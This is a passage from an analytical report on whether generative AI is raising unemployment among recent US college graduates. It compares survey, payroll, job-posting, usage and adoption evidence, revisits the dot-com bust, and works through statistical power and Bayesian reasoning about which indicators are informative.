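The researchers also tested whether unemployment in 2026 was linked to particular occupations. They found some evidence of a link with remote work, but no significant link with AI exposure.

The choice of earlier years is a bigger problem. Fairlie and Wu compare 2026 with the four summers before it because economists disagree about when AI's effects began. This tests for a jump in 2026, but if AI had been raising graduate unemployment since 2024, the summers of 2024 and 2025 would already include some of its effect, and 2026 could look ordinary. A comparison with 2022 alone shows a rise of one point, but hiring was exceptionally strong in 2022.

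### How large a rise the survey could miss

A finding of "no significant rise" can mean that there was no rise or that the sample was too small to detect one. The CPS reaches at most a few thousand recent graduates in a summer, and it interviews many of the same people in consecutive months, so three months of data provide less information than three separate samples would.

A rough calculation gives the size of effect that Fairlie and Wu could have detected. If the unemployment rate is about 7% and each summer has an effective sample of 2,000 graduates in the labor force, the standard error for one summer is the square root of 0.07 × 0.93 ÷ 2,000, or 0.57 points. The difference between 2026 and the average of four earlier summers has a standard error of 0.57 × √(1 + 1/4), or 0.64 points. For an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, the true effect must be about 2.8 times that.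 The effective sample is an assumption, so the table also gives results for half and twice as many:

| Effective sample per summer | Smallest rise that would be significant | Rise with an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.8 points | 2.5 points |
| 2,000 | 1.3 points | 1.8 points |
| 4,000 | 0.9 points | 1.3 points |

A comparison group adds sampling error, so an effect would have to be somewhat larger for the difference-in-differences to detect it. With the middle sample size, the one-point rise since summer 2022 has a 95% interval from about −0.6 to +2.6 points, which includes both no change and a relative rise of more than a third.

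Older graduates would dilute an effect on the newest class, as they do in the table by major. If the class of 2026 made up a quarter of the group, its unemployment rate would have to rise by about 7 points to raise the group's average by 1.8. Fairlie and Wu's results are good evidence against a collapse in the graduate job market in summer 2026, but they do not rule out an effect of about a point across the group, or of several points among the class of 2026.

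### Fewer exposed jobs without higher unemployment

Fairlie and Wu list the Stanford study, Tucker, Hyman and colleagues, and Westby, Modestino and Cheng (2026) among the research that finds sizeable declines in employment or hiring, or changes in unemployment claims, in work exposed to AI. Converting the payroll figures into numbers of people removes most of the apparent conflict between these findings and Fairlie and Wu's own result.

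In November 2022, about 57 of every 100 young workers in the ADP sample were in the two most exposed quintiles. The table applies the 11% fall and the 10% rise to that split. The last column shows a hypothetical case in which no jobs disappear, but about five of every 100 young workers are in less exposed jobs instead of exposed ones.

| | November 2022 | June 2026 | Five people change type of job |
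|---|---|---|---|
| In exposed jobs | 57 | 50.7 | 51.8 |
| In less exposed jobs | 43 | 47.3 | 48.2 |
| Total working | 100 | 98 | 100 |
| Shortfall in exposed jobs | | 19% | 19% |

The same 19% gap can therefore appear even if no young person loses work. In the actual data, young people's total employment fell by only 2%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no meaningful change in how often workers switch between exposure groups, so any such shift must have happened mainly when people took their first jobs.

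Suppose that for every 100 young people working in 2022, seven were looking for work, an unemployment rate of 6.5%. If employment then fell by two and both people kept looking for work, the rate would rise 1.9 points to 8.4%, an increase Fairlie and Wu would have had a reasonable chance of detecting. If one kept looking and the other returned to study, the rate would rise one point to 7.5%, which they would probably have missed.

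If all six young people missing from exposed jobs had become unemployed, however, the unemployment rate would have risen by about 6 points. That increase would have been obvious, so most of them must have found other work or left the labor force, unless the payroll sample overstates the loss.

The calculation has two limits. Employment in the ADP sample grew by 6% across all ages, so the 2% fall may understate how many jobs young people missed. The payroll figures also include people without degrees, while Fairlie and Wu's rate covers graduates in every kind of job, including nursing and teaching. In the graduate rate, job gains among nurses could offset a sharp decline among young programmers.

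If graduates were settling for work less exposed to AI, underemployment should be rising. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) reports that the New York Fed's underemployment rate rose by only one point between the first and third quarters of 2026, passing 42% in the second. The Economic Policy Institute reports only a slight rise in underemployment over three years. Some graduates may be taking jobs that don't require a degree, but the change is too small to account for many missing hires. Some less exposed jobs also require a degree, and neither rate would change if graduates took those.

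The effect on the whole labor market is smaller still. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the ADP sample, so a 2% fall in their employment amounts to less than 0.2% of all jobs. Atkinson and Yamco find that employment declines are linked to AI exposure only among younger workers, and infer that the effect on total unemployment is slight. SIEPR reports that unemployment is rising in the most exposed occupations, but no faster than in the least exposed.

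## What job postings, AI usage and company adoption show

Job postings appear when employers begin to look for workers, before any new employee starts work and shows up in payroll records. Data on AI use and adoption show whether employers have the technology that is supposed to replace graduates. Postings, usage and adoption data are available sooner than unemployment by major and can help separate AI from other causes of weak hiring, but none of them measures unemployment among graduates.

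### Postings fell before ChatGPT's release

Lightcast, a data company, collects job postings every day from more than 220,000 online sources, so a fall in recruiting can show up within weeks. It sorts the postings by occupation and seniority. *Looking for the Ladder* (Iscenko and Curto Millet, 2026) analyzed 238 million American postings from September 2019 to August 2025. Postings in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT's release, and fell sharply for the rest of the year.

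Employers also needed time to adopt AI. OpenAI began letting other businesses build ChatGPT's model into their own software in March 2023, and it launched a company version of ChatGPT with privacy guarantees that August. In the last quarter of 2023, fewer than 6% of firms with at least 250 employees told the Census Bureau that they used AI to produce goods or services.

Iscenko and Curto Millet both work at Google, which sells AI products, but economists at the New York Fed reached the same conclusion about timing. *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (2026) also uses Lightcast postings, but bases its exposure scores on how people use Claude. It compares postings each quarter for occupations that score at least 0.2 with postings for all others. The exposed group began to fall behind before 2022, and the gap stopped growing after 2023. If AI were responsible, the gap should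 not have opened until late 2022, and it probably should have widened each year as adoption spread.

In *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) estimate how much job postings change with each additional unit of AI exposure, rather than splitting occupations into two groups. They found slightly fewer postings and slightly more moves into unemployment in more exposed occupations, but neither result is statistically distinguishable from zero.

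AI therefore probably did not cause the first fall in postings. The findings are less informative about 2025 and 2026, when a fading technology slump could have hidden a growing effect of AI.

### Equal falls for junior and senior roles

Iscenko and Curto Millet found that junior and senior job postings in exposed occupations fell roughly in parallel from spring 2022, and junior postings stabilized sooner. The New York Fed economists found no clear trend in the difference between the two.

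The equal falls in junior and senior job postings count against the second premise, that AI replaces beginners more readily than experienced staff. If it did, employers would advertise fewer junior roles but keep looking for senior people. The falls suggest that employers wanted fewer people at every level, as they would after overhiring or when borrowing becomes expensive. AI could also reduce demand at every level, but then graduates would not be affected first.

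The payroll records seem to contradict this, because employment in exposed jobs fell among people aged 22 to 25 and grew among those aged 35 to 49. Iscenko and Curto Millet attribute part of the difference to aging. Older groups gain members as younger colleagues age into them, but only hiring can replace workers who age out of the youngest group. If an occupation with equal numbers at every age from 22 to 65 hired and dismissed nobody for a year, its 22-to-25 group would shrink by 25% and the other groups would stay the same size.

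A smaller but lasting cut has a slower effect. Suppose an occupation hires 1,000 people a year, all aged 22, and then cuts this to 800 for good:

| Years after the cut | Workers aged 22–25 | Change from the start | Workers aged 35–49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,000 | | 15,000 |
| 1 | 3,800 | −5% | 15,000 |
| 2 | 3,600 | −10% | 15,000 |
| 3 | 3,400 | −15% | 15,000 |
| 4 | 3,200 | −20% | 15,000 |
| 5 | 3,200 | −20% | 15,000 |

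After a single fall in hiring, the young group keeps shrinking for four years. This could explain why the payroll gap was still widening in mid-2026 even though the postings gap stopped growing after 2023. If hiring in exposed jobs dropped in 2022 and 2023 and then stayed low, the payroll gap should level off by about 2027. If the gap keeps widening after that, hiring has probably fallen again.

Aging is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Experienced workers also quit, and an employer that stops hiring does not replace them, so the older group should shrink too, though more slowly. Instead, it grew by about 10% in the payroll records.

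### How postings can miss junior hiring

One job posting can lead to many hires. Suppose a bank has one posting for a graduate program with 50 places and a separate posting for each of ten senior jobs. If it halves the program and cancels five of the senior jobs, it hires 25 fewer graduates and five fewer senior people, but its junior postings stay at one while its senior postings fall from ten to five. Large employers also recruit graduates on campus or offer jobs to their interns, and some of those jobs never appear online.

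Postings can also overstate hiring, because employers can post the same job several times or advertise one they never fill. Revelio Labs' *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026) reports that postings per hire rose by 264% in a year. If postings had stayed level, that would mean hires fell by 73% (1 − 1 ÷ 3.64). The national hires rate has not fallen by anything close to that much, so most of the increase must come from extra advertisements or from the way Revelio counts them. A forecaster should therefore not convert a change in postings directly into a change in hires.

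Lambert and Schindler's counts of actual hires show fewer juniors and more seniors than before the pandemic. The counts cover all occupations, so they do not directly contradict the parallel falls within exposed occupations. But they are a reason to doubt that equal numbers of advertisements mean employers treat beginners equally.

### Exposure measured from actual use

Most exposure scores estimate what AI could do. Anthropic economists Massenkoff and McCrory built one from what people do with Claude. A task counts only if a language model could speed it up and people bring it to Claude often enough at work. The score then depends on how they use the model. In automating use, a person hands the task over. In augmenting use, the person works on it with the model, for example by asking for comments on a draft. Automating use gets full weight and augmenting use gets half:

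- Observed exposure = sum, over all tasks, of (share of working time × weight for how people use AI)

Here is the calculation for an invented programming job:

| Task | Share of working time | How people use AI | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write standard code | 40% | Automating | 1 | 0.40 |
| Find errors | 20% | Augmenting | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| Write documentation | 15% | Rarely, though AI could do it | 0 | 0 |
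| Meet customers | 25% | Not at all | 0 | 0 |

The job's observed exposure is 0.50, but it would rise to 0.65 if programmers also delegated documentation to AI. A score based only on AI's theoretical abilities would stay the same.

Actual use of AI is far below what is possible. By Anthropic's weighting, AI could in theory speed up 94% of the work in computer and mathematical occupations, but observed use covered only 33%. Computer programmers have the highest score for observed use of any occupation, at 75%, and data entry workers score 67%. About 30% of American workers, including cooks and mechanics, are in occupations that score zero.

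Using AI to automate tasks threatens beginners more than using it as an aid. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) found that people tend to automate tasks typical of junior occupations and to use AI as an aid in tasks typical of senior ones. This supports the second premise at the level of tasks, but it does not show what happens to jobs, because AI that assists workers can also let an employer manage with fewer of them, as in the call center example.

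### Steady unemployment and fewer new starts

Anthropic's economists compared unemployment among the quarter of workers most exposed to AI with unemployment among workers with no measured exposure. The gap has barely changed since ChatGPT's release. They estimate that they could have detected a relative rise of about one percentage point. Because unemployment in the exposed group was only about 3%, they could have missed a rise of almost a third, but they would have clearly seen a doubling like the one in the Great Recession.

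The 14% drop in young people's rate of starting exposed jobs is much less certain. It is barely statistically significant, so its 95% confidence interval runs from almost zero to about 28%. People also make mistakes when they report job changes in surveys.

The timing and age pattern also make the estimate more credible. Rates of new job starts in exposed and unexposed occupations visibly diverged in 2024, when the Stanford within-firm comparisons first show a significant effect. The monthly rate stayed at about 2% for unexposed jobs and fell by about half a percentage point for exposed ones. Workers over 25 had no such decline. *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation* (Ahn and Carollo, 2026) also found that rates of finding and switching jobs fell more among workers with high AI exposure and adoption than among others.

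Usage data can mislead because they don't show how AI use affects employers' hiring decisions. A programmer who uses Claude for work tasks raises the occupation's usage score, whether the employer then hires fewer programmers or takes on more projects. Claude's users also do a lot of coding, and the data leave out work that employers automate with other companies' models. Usage is recorded immediately, but outsiders see the data only when Anthropic publishes them.

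Surveying workers avoids relying on one company's data. Hartley and colleagues surveyed about 25,000 Americans between December 2024 and March 2026 and found that between 35% and 40% of workers were using generative AI at work by late 2025. On average, workers put their chance of losing their job to it within two years at 20%. Those who used it ten more hours a week gave estimates 3.2 percentage points higher, even among people in similar occupations. This may be because heavy users have learned what AI can do, or because anxious workers use it more. These estimates are forecasts, and the researchers found no significant rise in layoffs to match them.

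### How many firms use AI

The Census Bureau asks a rotating sample of about 1.2 million businesses whether they used AI in the past two weeks, and publishes results every two weeks. Its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 19.8% of businesses used AI in early May 2026. The share was 39.7% in the information sector, which includes software publishers, and about 14% in retail. The overall share for the second quarter was just over 21%, according to TechInformed.

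Part of the apparent doubling in these rates in little more than a year comes from a change in the survey question. Until November 2025 the survey asked about AI use "in producing goods or services", which could exclude a firm that used it only for emails or accounts. The survey now asks about any business function. This raised the measured rate, so forecasters should not join the old and new figures into one series. Adoption was growing quickly even under the old wording, by 68% in the year to September 2025, according to Allen (2026) in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*. The Federal Reserve (2026) notes that about 9% of firms at the start of 2025 planned to use AI within six months, and that adoption had met this expectation by the end of June.

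The adoption rate also depends on whether a survey counts firms or people. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) reports that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, but that those firms employed 32% of workers, because large firms adopt more often. Allen puts the share of individuals who use generative AI for work at about 41%. Some of them use it without their employer's involvement, so a survey of firms may miss them.

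Adoption figures help to date any effect of AI on graduates. Few large firms were using AI in their main business when the Census Bureau collected the 2023 answers behind the viral unemployment chart. Adoption was much wider by 2026, which supports Fairlie and Wu's decision to look for an effect that year. But adoption can rise whether hiring grows, shrinks or stays the same, so the figures are useful mainly when researchers can link them to jobs at the same firms.

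### Junior jobs at firms that recruit for AI

Exposure scores treat all programmers alike, whether or not their employers use AI, so a slump in demand for programmers can look like an effect of AI. Adoption data let researchers compare programmers at firms that use AI with those at firms that don't. A general slump would affect both groups, so if junior jobs disappear only at firms that adopt AI, and only after they adopt it, AI is a much more likely cause.

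Hosseini and Lichtinger made this comparison in a study they revised in May 2026, using online résumés and job postings from about 281,000 American firms. They count a firm as an adopter if it has advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had done so. These firms made up 3.7% of the sample but had about 16% of its jobs.

Junior employment followed the same trend at firms that adopted AI and at other firms from 2015 to 2022. From early 2023 it fell at adopters, and after six quarters it was about 9% lower relative to the other firms. Senior employment at adopters kept growing. The fall in junior employment came mainly from slower hiring, as junior employees became less likely to leave.

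The researchers then compared juniors with seniors inside each firm, a method called triple difference. These invented changes in employment show how it works:

| | Juniors | Seniors | Juniors minus seniors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopters | −5% | +6% | −11 points |
| Other firms | +2% | +4% | −2 points |
| Difference | | | −9 points |

The estimate was again about 9% after subtracting the change in senior employment from the change in junior employment. This subtraction would remove the effect of a bad year that reduced both at adopting companies. Within these companies, junior jobs also declined more in exposed occupations, and tasks that AI can do became less common in advertisements for junior roles.

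This is some of the strongest evidence that AI reduces entry-level hiring, but the timing of the fall is hard to explain. It began within months of ChatGPT's release, and the main comparison counts a firm as an adopter in 2023 even if it first advertised an AI role in 2025. Frank and colleagues add that junior employment in the study's overall figures had already flattened relative to senior employment by mid-2022. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms cut hiring early because they expected AI to take over the work. The experiment with German tax advisers counts against this explanation, because the advisers' hiring plans did not follow their beliefs.

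A separate analysis handles timing better by tracking junior employment before and after the quarter in which each firm first advertised an AI role. Junior employment showed no unusual trend in the eight quarters before, started to decline about two quarters after, and was 8% lower after eight quarters.

Even if AI caused the whole 9% fall in junior jobs at adopting firms, it would have directly removed only about 1.4% of junior jobs in the sample (0.09 × 0.16). This assumes that adopting firms, which have 16% of all jobs, also have 16% of junior jobs. The true effect could be larger, because firms that use AI without advertising for specialists count as non-adopters.

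### Danish records

*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) uses worker surveys, which can detect AI adoption that doesn't appear in job postings. The surveys covered Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations, including software developers, accountants and teachers, in late 2023 and again in late 2024. The second survey had 25,000 respondents from 7,000 workplaces. Statistics Denmark linked the answers to monthly records of everyone's pay, hours and occupation through December 2024.

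Workers who used chatbots earned more than those who did not, but they had already earned more before ChatGPT existed. After its release, the earnings and hours of the two groups changed by the same amount, and the estimates rule out average effects larger than 2%. The result held for daily users and for those who said they saved more than an hour a day. An earlier version of the study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), had ruled out effects larger than 1%.

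Denmark has also lost early-career jobs in several exposed occupations, including software development and customer support. Humlum and Vestergaard tested whether the losses were larger at the 43% of workplaces that encourage chatbot use. They were not. The early-career share of employment at those workplaces fell by at most a third of a percentage point relative to others. Their upper limit for AI's contribution to the national decline follows from this:

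- Largest possible effect across all workplaces: 0.43 × 0.33 = 0.14 percentage points
- Actual fall in the early-career share: about 0.6 points
- Largest share that adoption could explain: 0.14 ÷ 0.6, or about 23%

The Danish limit of a third of a percentage point can be compared with the American estimate. Early-career workers held about 8% of the jobs, so the limit is about 4% of their employment. The Danish data therefore rule out a 9% fall, which would have been about 0.7 points.

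The two results can both be right, because encouraging staff to use a chatbot is a much smaller step than hiring someone to rebuild the firm's work around AI. Most chatbot users in Denmark said they used the time they saved for other tasks. The Danish records also end before AI agents spread. If firms without chatbots also cut hiring because they expected AI to improve, the records would show no difference between them and firms with chatbots.

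### Why adopters may differ from other firms

Firms choose whether to adopt AI, and their reasons may also affect their hiring. A growing firm can afford new software and also needs more staff, which makes AI look good for jobs. AI looks harmful when a firm buys it to cut costs and stops recruiting for the same reason.

PYMNTS's *AI Adoption Fuels Hiring, Not Layoffs, New Data Shows* describes a study by Revelio Labs and Ramp, a corporate card issuer that can see what firms spend on AI. Among 21,559 American firms, those that spent the most on AI per employee increased their headcount by 10.2% in the two years after they started, and their entry-level headcount by 12%. Hosseini and Lichtinger also used Revelio's workforce records but found fewer junior jobs at firms that adopted AI. The two studies cover different firms, and those that spent the most on AI may have been expanding anyway.

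Liu and Webber (2026), in *AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior*, found a pattern that fits this explanation. They followed more than a million firms from September 2023 to November 2025 and measured adoption by the share of postings in which a firm asked for AI skills. Firms with a higher share posted slightly more jobs a month later, but the link was gone after a year. This looks more like temporary recruiting drives than a lasting effect of AI, and Liu and Webber do not interpret the link as causal.

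They also compared 72 industries using the Census Bureau's AI adoption rates and found no sign that postings fell where adoption was higher. This test is less precise. With adoption measured six months earlier, the 95% interval for an industry with adoption 10 percentage points higher runs from about 4% fewer postings to 3% more. Both tests count all postings together, so they would show no change if an employer replaced ten junior postings with ten senior ones.

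| Study | What counts as adoption | Data end | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosseini and Lichtinger | Advertising for someone to build AI into the firm's work | Early 2025 | Junior employment down about 9% relative to other firms |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Encouraging staff to use chatbots | December 2024 | No measurable change in early-career employment |
| Ramp and Revelio, in PYMNTS | Heavy spending on AI per employee | February 2026 | Entry-level headcount up 12% in two years |
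| Liu and Webber | Share of the firm's postings that ask for AI skills | November 2025 | Total postings almost unchanged |

Job postings identify a particularly narrow group of AI adopters. Indeed Hiring Lab found that 1% of hiring firms published almost 90% of AI-related postings in 2025. Those firms may differ from others in size, pay or remote work. Subtracting the change for seniors from the change for juniors does not remove the effect of a factor, such as remote work, that mainly affects juniors.

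Hosseini and Lichtinger's result held when they compared firms in the same industry, and junior employment did not react more strongly to unexpected changes in interest rates at AI adopters than at other firms. These checks make the technology slump and monetary policy less likely explanations, but firms that chose AI may still differ in other ways from firms that did not. An experiment that gave AI tools to randomly chosen firms would avoid this problem.

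Résumé data could also show whether AI adoption affects some college majors more than others. Hosseini and Lichtinger grouped junior workers by university and found the largest declines among graduates of mid-ranked universities. Online profiles usually list a field of study, so researchers could test whether computing graduates lose more entry-level jobs than philosophy graduates at firms known to use AI. That would test the third premise without relying on exposure scores alone.

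## How the signal compares with its alternatives

The fifth premise is that unemployment by major gives forecasters an earlier warning than better evidence does. In 2025, the viral chart circulated in spring, before the Stanford study of payroll records appeared in August. But Stanford now publishes the payroll figures every month, while the newest unemployment rates by major are for 2024. Job postings in exposed occupations had also peaked in spring 2022, almost three years before the chart circulated.

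Forecasters also need to know how often an indicator gives false alarms. The dot-com bust of the early 2000s is a useful test because technology hiring collapsed long before generative AI existed.

### Computing graduates after the dot-com bust

The technology-heavy NASDAQ index fell 78% between March 2000 and October 2002. Unemployment among electrical and electronics engineers rose from 1.3% in 2000 to 6.2% in 2003, according to socalTECH's *Engineering Unemployment Rate Still At Record Highs* (2004). Czujko reports that the rate for computer programmers was 9.0% in early 2004.

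The figures by major were much less alarming. The National Science Foundation's *Characteristics of Recent Science and Engineering Graduates* (2006) covers people who graduated in science, engineering or health between July 2000 and June 2002. In October 2003, 4.9% of computing graduates with bachelor's degrees were unemployed (4,000 of the 80,900 in the labor force). The rate was 5.5% across all the fields surveyed and about 6.9% in psychology. The difference between 4.9% and 5.5% could be due to chance, but computing's rate was not unusually high.

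Pay was a clearer signal than unemployment. Recent computing graduates in full-time jobs had median pay of $51,000 in April 2001, according to the National Science Foundation's *Employment Outcomes of Recent Science and Engineering Graduates Vary by Field*. By October 2003 the median had fallen 12% to $45,000, while engineering graduates' pay had risen from $49,000 to $50,000. About 46% of the computing graduates who were working and not studying full time had jobs outside science and engineering, although that category may include some computing support jobs.

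Bound and Morales (2018), in *Workforce Trends in Computer Science*, found that in the years after the boom, more people earned computing degrees than went on to work as computer scientists, the reverse of the pattern during the boom. Many graduates probably avoided unemployment by taking other work.

Computing graduates seem to have behaved differently in the recent slump than after the dot-com bust. Through 2024 they mostly stayed in their usual occupations, and some may have been waiting for a technology job. This could help explain why their unemployment rate was 2.8 points above the average for all majors in 2024 but not above average in 2003. Graduating classes in computing are also about twice as large now, and the 2003 survey left out the humanities and business. The high rate today therefore does not prove that demand for computing graduates has fallen further than it did after the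 dot-com bust.

Computing jobs in the United States recovered from the crash, although an observer in early 2004 could easily have taken the 9% rate for programmers as a sign that their work was disappearing. According to Stanford University's *What happened during the downturn in the 2000s?*, many people believed that automation or offshoring would soon eliminate computing jobs. By then technology firms were already hiring at their pre-crash rate. A 2006 report from the ACM, a computing society, found more information technology jobs in the United States than at the height of the boom.

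Unemployment by major would not have caused this false alarm, but only because it barely changed during the slump. The data would also have come too late. *Recent Engineering and Computer Science Graduates Continue to Earn the Highest Salaries* (Tsapogas, 2005) published the first results in December 2005, 26 months after the date they describe.

### Later enrollment and careers

After the dot-com crash, students reacted more strongly than the job market justified. *Tech Bust Zaps Interest in Computer Careers* (Pham, 2004) reported that computer science enrollment fell by 23% between 2002 and 2003. Enrollment did not recover substantially until after 2007. *Local Labor Markets and Human Capital Investments* (Weinstein, 2022) found that shocks such as the crash changed students' majors most at universities in the hardest-hit areas. Falling enrollment can therefore show that students have seen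 a local slump, even if their fear of automation is mistaken.

The bust also had lasting effects on workers. Jin (2026), in *Essays on Local Labor Markets*, compared college-educated workers in areas where unemployment rose by different amounts. For several years, those in harder-hit areas were less likely to have jobs, but their employment eventually recovered. Most of the effect fell on technology workers. A slump can depress employment for years without automation, so the length of the current one is only weak evidence that AI is the cause.

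First jobs were also a poor guide to later careers. *Beware of tech bubbles* (Hombert and Matray, 2020) followed skilled French workers who entered the technology sector during the boom, between 1998 and 2001. They started on 5% more than similar people in other sectors, but by 2015 they earned almost 7% less. People who entered technology between 2003 and 2005 started on slightly lower pay than their peers and had caught up by 2015. Hombert and Matray suspect that technical skills learned during the boom became obsolete unusually fast.

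### Majors in ordinary recessions

Recessions hurt graduates in some majors more than others. In *Cashier or Consultant?*, Altonji, Kahn and Speer (2016) studied Americans who graduated between 1974 and 2011. Graduating into a large recession reduced first-year earnings by about 10% on average, but by less in majors that usually pay well. In the Great Recession, the losses were larger than expected from earlier recessions and differed less between majors.

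Computing is a high-paying major, so an ordinary recession should hurt its graduates less than most. When they do worse than others, the cause is more likely to be specific to their field, such as a technology slump or AI, but the comparison cannot distinguish between those two. Forecasters also cannot subtract a standard recession effect for each major, because the pattern across majors changed in the Great Recession.

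Young workers are also more sensitive to the business cycle. Bound and Morales found that the number of computer scientists aged 23 to 29 fluctuated more than the total number. If employment falls among young programmers but not older ones, the cause could be an ordinary slump. The same pattern in customer service or office work is stronger evidence for AI, because a technology slump should affect those jobs less.

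The National Science Foundation's *Science and Engineering Labor Force* describes the experience of new graduates as often the most sensitive indicator of change in the science and engineering labor market. It also shows that one measure is not enough, because different measures can suggest opposite conclusions about whether the market is improving. Between 2001 and 2003, unemployment among people with new doctorates rose from 1.3% to 2.1%, but the share who could not find full-time work related to their degree fell from 3.4% to 1.9%.

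### Seven indicators compared

| Indicator | Delay | Sample | What it observes | Closeness to AI use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment by major | 14–25 months for the 2024 edition | About 1% of the population, but few unemployed people per major | Graduates aged 22–27, by major | None without exposure scores |
| First-destination surveys | Roughly a year nationally, less at single universities | Universities that award 29% of bachelor's degrees | The newest class, by major | None without exposure scores |
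| Monthly graduate unemployment | Weeks | A few thousand recent graduates at most | Graduates, by age and occupation | None without exposure scores |
| Payroll records | About two months | 4.6 million workers at 25,000 firms | Jobs, by age and occupation | Indirect, through exposure scores |
| Job postings | Days or weeks | More than 220,000 online sources | Advertisements, by occupation and seniority | Indirect, except postings that ask for AI skills |
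| AI usage data | Depends on when the company publishes | Users of one company's models | Tasks | Direct, but no information on hiring |
| Adoption surveys | Weeks | About 1.2 million businesses, in rotation | Firms | Direct, but little information on jobs |

Of the seven indicators, two record majors and two others record AI use, but none records both. First-destination surveys are the best of the seven for studying majors, because older graduates do not dilute the results. Payroll records are better for quickly detecting a change in young people's employment.

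Some adoption surveys also ask about jobs. SIEPR notes that only 5% of firms in the Census Bureau's survey report that AI has affected their employment, with equal numbers reporting gains and losses. In a separate survey by the Atlanta Fed, 80% of executives said AI had not yet changed their headcount or improved productivity. These answers are evidence against widespread displacement so far, though a manager who leaves a junior post unfilled may not attribute that to AI.

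State records can link majors to jobs without a survey. Townsend's *Computer Science and the Future* uses North Carolina's records to follow two decades of computer science graduates from the state's public universities. Two years after graduation, a smaller share of the class of 2023 worked in each of four major sectors than in earlier classes. The sectors included finance and manufacturing, so the decline was not confined to technology firms. But the number of these graduates grew from 376 in 2010 to 1,944 in 2024, and more competition for jobs could also have lowered the shares. State wage records also usually miss people who move out of state.

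### How much a high rate should change a forecast

Bayes' rule is a way to calculate how much a piece of evidence should change the probability of a hypothesis. The change depends on how likely the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true and how likely it would be if the hypothesis were false.

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that AI is displacing new graduates. If it is, the forecaster expects unemployment among computing graduates to rise with a probability of 80%. If it is not, a rise still has a probability of 60%, because technology slumps, large graduating classes and slow hiring can all cause one. In 100 such situations:

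- AI is displacing graduates and unemployment rises in 30 × 0.8 = 24.
- AI is not displacing graduates and unemployment rises in 70 × 0.6 = 42.
- The probability of displacement after a rise is 24 ÷ (24 + 42), or 36%.

The rise in unemployment has increased the probability by only 6 points. A more specific indicator would be a fall in junior jobs at firms that adopt AI but not at similar firms. Assume that this has a 60% chance of appearing if displacement is happening and a 15% chance if it is not:

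| Evidence | Chance if AI displaces graduates | Chance if it does not | Probability of displacement if it appears | Probability if it does not appear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing graduates' unemployment rises | 80% | 60% | 36% | 18% |
| Junior jobs fall only at AI adopters | 60% | 15% | 63% | 17% |

The second indicator would miss displacement more often, but it is much stronger evidence when it appears, because fewer other causes produce it. The first is more informative when it fails to rise, because that would lower the probability by 12 points, twice as much as a rise would increase it.

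These percentages are judgments, and a forecaster who thinks slumps are rarer would choose a figure below 60%. At 40%, a rise in unemployment would increase the probability of displacement to 46%.

Adding more indicators helps less if they share a confounder. Suppose four others, such as software postings and technology layoffs, have the same 80% and 60% chances of signaling trouble. If all five were independent and all signaled trouble, they would multiply the odds of displacement by (0.8 ÷ 0.6)^5, or 4.2, and raise its probability to 64%. But if the five always move together, the other four add no information, and the probability stays at 36%. Real indicators fall between these extremes.

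Several studies of young workers use different datasets but cover the same years and rely on similar AI exposure scores. When they agree, an error in one dataset is unlikely to explain the result, but a common cause, such as the spread of remote work, still could.

### Trackers and forecasts

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) brings together several of these sources. Its Canaries Dashboard, a joint project with ADP's research arm, updates the payroll results monthly. Between November 2022 and April 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 shrank by 3.8% a year in the most exposed fifth of occupations and grew by 2.0% a year in the least exposed fifth. For workers of all ages, employment grew by 1.1% a year in the most exposed fifth and 2.0% a year in the least exposed.

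The dashboard is much faster than the table by major, but its fixed set of firms leaves out young companies, which may hire differently. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab describes the sample as a source of potential early signals, not a measure of the whole labor market. The lab's director, Erik Brynjolfsson, was also careful about the cause when he said "Whatever it is, it's not going away" in an interview (Lichtenberg, 2026, *‘It’s not going away’*).

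A second part of the project, the Transformation Tracker, uses published rules to classify 12 signs of explosive economic growth driven by AI. In May 2026, seven showed no evidence of such growth, three showed mild evidence and two showed strong evidence. Fixed rules make it harder to reinterpret a result afterwards, but they do not ensure that an indicator is specific to AI. For example, one of the two indicators rated strong is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, which was rising long before generative AI.

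Lichtenberg reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that the United States is losing roughly 11,000 jobs a month to AI, with young people bearing a disproportionate share. That is 132,000 a year, or less than 0.1% of a labor force of about 170 million. Recent graduates make up about 5% of the labor force, or 8.5 million people. If a third of the losses fell on them and everyone affected kept looking for work, their unemployment rate would rise by about 0.5 percentage points in a year. A rise that small could easily go undetected in one summer of survey data, so Goldman's estimate is compatible with the steady graduate unemployment that Fairlie and Wu found in 2026.

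Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Axios in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10% and 20%. Graduate unemployment alone could not confirm this forecast. Recent graduates make up about 5% of the labor force, so even a 10-point rise in their unemployment rate would add only about 0.5 points to the national rate. To expect 20% unemployment, a forecaster would also need evidence that displacement was spreading to experienced workers, such as payroll records for older age groups or unemployment claims.

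### A better version of the signal

Forecasters could get more out of data on majors by grouping the majors by AI exposure, based on the jobs that graduates held before 2020. They could separately check majors on which the published rankings disagree, such as engineering and education. Computing should have its own group, so that forecasters don't mistake a technology slump for an effect on exposed majors in general.

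The indicator should cover only the newest class, about six months after graduation. Its main measure could be the share of graduates in jobs that usually require a degree:

- Share in graduate jobs = employment-to-population ratio × (1 − underemployment rate)

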